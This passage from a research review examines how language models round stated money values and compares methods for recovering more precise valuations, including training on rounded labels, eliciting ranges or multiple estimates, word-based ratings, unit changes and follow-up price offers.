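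This approach suits language models because a researcher can ask one model hundreds of valuation questions. The questions would need to cover a range of amounts, because a model might give exact answers of $7 and $12 but round everything near $100. They would also need to be asked under the same conditions as in the main study. The GPT-5.4 models rounded their portfolio percentages much less after a web search, so a rounding habit inferred from answers without search would give intervals too wide for answers with search.

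Occasional rounding is harder to handle. If a model answers $97 for one good and $100 for twenty others worth between $80 and $130, its most precise answer, $97, suggests that it rounds to the nearest dollar. Intervals based on that rounding would be far too narrow for the other twenty goods.

The intervals don't show whether an answer was rounded from an exact value. Manski and Molinari suggest that people may round to simplify communication or because they have only partial knowledge. A better question might recover the exact value if the rounding was for simplicity, but if it reflects partial knowledge, the interval may be the most precise answer available.

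### Training a model on rounded labels

Rounding also causes problems in standard training, because the model learns to reproduce the rounded figures it receives. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026) instead reward the model for the total probability it gives to all values compatible with the label (*Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels*). If a label of $100 stands for $75 to $149, the model may put its probability anywhere in that range.

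Adding up the probabilities of 75 separate amounts would be slow, and a finer scale could have thousands. Yan and colleagues avoid this by writing every number with a fixed count of digits, so that 75 becomes 075. The range then splits into three groups:

- 075 to 079, which start with 07 and continue with a digit from 5 to 9
- 080 to 099, which start with 08 or 09
- 100 to 149, which start with 1 and continue with a digit from 0 to 4

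The probabilities of the digits that can follow 08 add up to 1, so the total probability for 080 to 089 is the probability of writing 0 and then 8. The same shortcut works for the other groups. The calculation requires only the model's digit probabilities along the two ends of the range, and the time per training step barely changed when Yan and colleagues increased the number of possible values from one hundred to one million.

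They tested the method on artificial data for which they knew the true distribution. Some labels were exact, while the others gave a rounding interval or only an upper or lower limit. They compared their method with training on the exact labels alone and with replacing each inexact label by a single representative value. The table shows the average error in the distribution the model learned, multiplied by 1,000:

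| Share of exact labels | All compatible values | Exact labels only | One representative value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.0 | 15.9 | 29.2 |
| None | 6.8 | Not possible | 34.1 |

With only exact labels, the error was 3.8. When 10%, 20% or 50% of the labels were exact, training on representative values was worse than discarding the inexact labels. The model had learned the heaps, with large jumps in its distribution near the centres of the rounding intervals.

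The method also helped on real data, but by less. In a set of 14,850 drug-safety measurements, about 30% of the training labels gave only a limit, such as "above the highest concentration tested". The method's average prediction loss over all test reports was 4.68, against 5.08 for training on exact labels alone and 4.96 for representative values. On the exact test reports, however, training on exact labels alone did slightly better (6.79 against 6.86). A second test used the running times of computer programs, with artificial time limits hiding 45% of the training results. The method's error was 6.8% lower than with exact labels alone, and 5.3% lower when Yan and colleagues repeated the comparison with a larger model.

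Both real datasets mainly test how well the method handles limits, so the evidence about rounding comes from the artificial data. The method also assumes that every value in an interval is equally likely to produce the label. This would be wrong if people who would pay $110 say "$100" but people who would pay $90 say "$90". An answer of $100 would then suggest a value in the upper part of the interval, and the training would not account for this.

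The method also cannot recover the value behind a $100 answer from a model that has already been trained. But it could keep a model from learning round-number heaping when developers train it on survey answers.

### Asking for a range

A respondent who isn't sure of a value can give two figures instead of one. Braun, Rehdanz and Schmidt (2016), in *Validity of Willingness to Pay Measures under Preference Uncertainty*, tested this in two German surveys with almost 1,500 participants. The surveys covered a little-known proposal to cool the planet by injecting particles into the stratosphere. Most respondents preferred to meet the climate target through renewable energy and efficiency instead. One survey asked those who did for the most they would pay each month for this option. The other asked for an amount they would definitely pay and an amount at which they would definitely stop preferring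 it.

The single amounts averaged €44. The ranges averaged €52 to €126, with a midpoint of €89. People who strongly opposed the particle proposal should have been willing to pay more to avoid it, but the single amounts had almost no correlation with acceptance of the proposal (0.03). The midpoints of the ranges had a correlation of −0.24, in the expected direction. The median single amount was €20 among people who strongly disagreed with the proposal and also among those who somewhat agreed. The median midpoint fell from €75 among those who strongly disagreed to €27.50 among those who strongly agreed.

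People who gave €20 as a single amount may have held different values that the ranges revealed, but Braun and colleagues did not test this. Averaging the two ends of a range also creates more possible answers. A person who says €50 and €100 gets a midpoint of €75, which is not a prominent number, even though both ends may be rounded. Ranges did not make people more consistent over time. The correlation between original and repeated answers was 0.42 for ranges and 0.45 for single amounts. The two main surveys were also almost a year apart, which may explain some of the difference in amounts.

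A language model could give the same range, such as $50 to $150, for every good, and the two figures would then contain no more information than a single $100. Informative ranges should be narrower for something with a familiar price, such as a cup of coffee, than for a cleaner river.

### Asking for several estimates

A model can also list several estimates with a probability for each. In an example from *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, an OpenAI model estimated how likely it was that a keen birdwatcher drove a truck for a living and belonged to a birdwatching club. Its direct answer was 2%. In a separate conversation, it gave five estimates from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%. The two answers are practically the same, although the second looks more precise.

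The study found that this format did not help consistently. Of 45 tests planned in advance, 11 confirmed an effect in the predicted direction. Only one effect exceeded the study's threshold for meaningful size, and it was an increase in error.

Asking a model for weights may do more harm than using them. In a later experiment, requesting weights along with the estimates affected the estimates themselves, raising the average error on probability problems by 2.75 percentage points. Using those weights instead of a plain average changed the error by only about 0.05 points.

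The five estimates are not independent, because the model writes each one with the earlier ones in its context. These tests used probabilities and factual quantities, and asking for several estimates might work better for dollar values. A useful test would compare the averages with thresholds from yes-or-no questions about the same goods, since an average could be less round without being closer to the amount the model would accept.

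### Asking for words

Researchers can have the model answer without numbers. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) compared models with 9,300 people who had rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to buy 57 proposed personal-care products. When GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash chose a number directly, they usually chose 3, while most people chose 4 or 5.

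Maier and colleagues then let the models answer in words. A separate program converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the reply was to five reference statements, one for each rating. The researchers subtracted the lowest of the five similarities from all of them and rescaled the results to add up to 1. For example, similarities of 0.60, 0.62, 0.68, 0.74 and 0.71 for ratings 1 to 5 become probabilities of 0%, 6%, 23%, 40% and 31%. A reply such as "I'd probably buy it" can therefore count partly as a 4 and partly as a 5.

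| Model and method | Similarity to human distribution (maximum 1) | Product ranking, as share of the best achievable correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct number | 0.26 | About 80% |
| GPT-4o, words | 0.88 | 90% |
| Gemini, direct number | 0.39 | About 80% |
| Gemini, words | 0.80 | About 90% |

The best achievable correlation here is the average correlation between two random halves of the human sample. The direct numbers ranked the products fairly well even though they clustered at 3, because the occasional 2 or 4 still helped distinguish products.

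Breaking up a heap into a realistic spread of answers does not by itself show that the new answers measure value better. When Maier and colleagues left out the age, income and other details of the customers Gemini was imitating, the similarity to the human distribution rose to 0.91, but the ranking score fell to 50% because the model rated nearly everything highly.

The results may also depend on the reference statements, which Maier and colleagues adjusted by hand for these 57 surveys.

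Dividing ratings can't produce an exchange rate, because a person might give a 4 to both a $3 toothbrush and a $300 coat, and a 4 does not mean twice the value of a 2. Writing reference statements with dollar amounts, such as "I would pay about $100", would bring back the list of round numbers. The researcher could instead vary the product's price and find where the reply changes from willing to unwilling, but this is equivalent to making yes-or-no offers.

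### Changing the unit

If a model gives 100 both when asked in dollars and when asked in euros, it may be repeating a number rather than expressing the same value in each currency. Dollars and euros make a weak test, though, because they are worth similar amounts. If a euro is worth $1.10, $100 is about €91, which a model that rounds to the nearest prominent number would also give as 100.

With that rounding rule, the highest value that rounds to a given figure is at most 2.24 times the lowest, so the test needs two units that differ by more than that factor. A US dollar is worth nearly eight Hong Kong dollars, so a model that answers 100 in both currencies can't be rounding the same value both times. The same applies to a model that would pay $100 a month and $100 a year for the same service, provided the service lasts equally long in both questions.

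If the numeral does change, the second answer can narrow the range of possible values. Suppose a good is worth $120 to a model, and the researcher asks about it in three currencies:

| Currency | Exact value | Stated answer | Implied range in US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| US dollar | 120 | 100 | $71–141 |
| Hong Kong dollar, worth US$0.13 | 923 | 1,000 | $92–184 |
| A currency worth one third of a US dollar | 360 | 500 | $105–236 |

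Only values from $105 to $141 fit all three answers. The top of that range is 34% above the bottom, compared with 100% for the dollar answer alone.

Asking for a value in several currencies works only if the model rounds separately in each one. A model that settles on US$100 and then converts it would write about HK$769, which looks precise but adds no information. The prompt should also keep the buyer and location the same, because a different currency might suggest a country with different prices. Changing the scale can also hide a habit without improving the answer. In the experiments on several estimates, models' answers matched figures from the prompt much less often when the response scale was smaller, but their probability estimates became less accurate.

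Changing the unit affects people's answers too. Damschroder, Ubel and colleagues (2007), in *An alternative approach for eliciting willingness-to-pay*, asked 961 people what they would pay to cure a below-the-knee amputation and to cure paraplegia. They randomly assigned each person to answer in dollars or as a percentage of their financial resources, and as a monthly payment or a total.

| Unit | Same answer for both conditions | Median, amputation | Median, paraplegia | Ratio of medians | Ratio of means |
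|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total dollars | 43% | $8,500 | $10,000 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Dollars a month | 55% | $150 | $200 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Percentage of total resources | 35% | 25% | 50% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Percentage of resources a month | 44% | 20% | 30% | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The implied exchange rate between the two cures ranges from 1.2 to 2.4, depending on the unit and the average. Rounding probably contributes to this spread, but a few very high dollar answers also raise the means, and people with little money may have given all they could afford for either cure.

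Percentages distinguished the two conditions best. A study using the percentage of total resources would need about 16 people to detect the difference, compared with 137 for total dollars. A researcher could use this format with a model by giving it a fixed budget and asking what share it would spend. The answers might heap on multiples of 5, as the portfolio percentages did. Small values are also awkward to express as percentages, since $12 is 0.025% of a $48,000 income.

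### Reading a round answer as "roughly"

The simplest correction is to read $100 as "about $100", as a listener would if a friend said it. In *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025) tested whether models interpret prices this way. They told GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro what someone had said about the price of a kettle, watch or laptop, and asked how likely various actual prices were. For example, if Daniel says his kettle cost $50, how likely is it to have cost $51?

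Tsvilodub and colleagues compared the probability of the exact stated price with that of other prices within $3. People slightly favoured the exact price when the stated number was precise, such as $51. The models favoured it when the number was round, and their effect was much larger. The models' estimates of what the items usually cost correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.93, so poor knowledge of ordinary prices was not the problem.

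A preference for round prices could explain the difference. If a model treats $50 as a more common price than $51, it might favour $50 when given either number. It would then appear to read "$50" exactly and "$51" loosely.

The models answered more like people when given a worked example of reasoning about what the speaker might want to convey and what such items normally cost. The correlation with human judgements rose from 0.37 to 0.60 for Gemini and from 0.41 to 0.58 for GPT-4o mini, but only from 0.53 to 0.56 for Claude. Shorter examples that mentioned only the speaker's goals or only typical prices helped about as much, so the full chain of reasoning did not seem necessary.

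These results concern prices that a model reads, and all three models date from 2024. A model might treat someone else's $50 as exact and still write $100 when its own value is vague. But the results make it risky to assume that a model uses round numbers the way a person does. When one model passes a valuation to another, the second may also treat a rough $100 as exact.

To find out how rough an answer of $100 is, a researcher could offer the model the same good at $90, $110 and $130 in new conversations. If the model refuses at $110, its answer can fairly be read as "about $100". If it accepts at $130, the rounding interval extends to at least $130.
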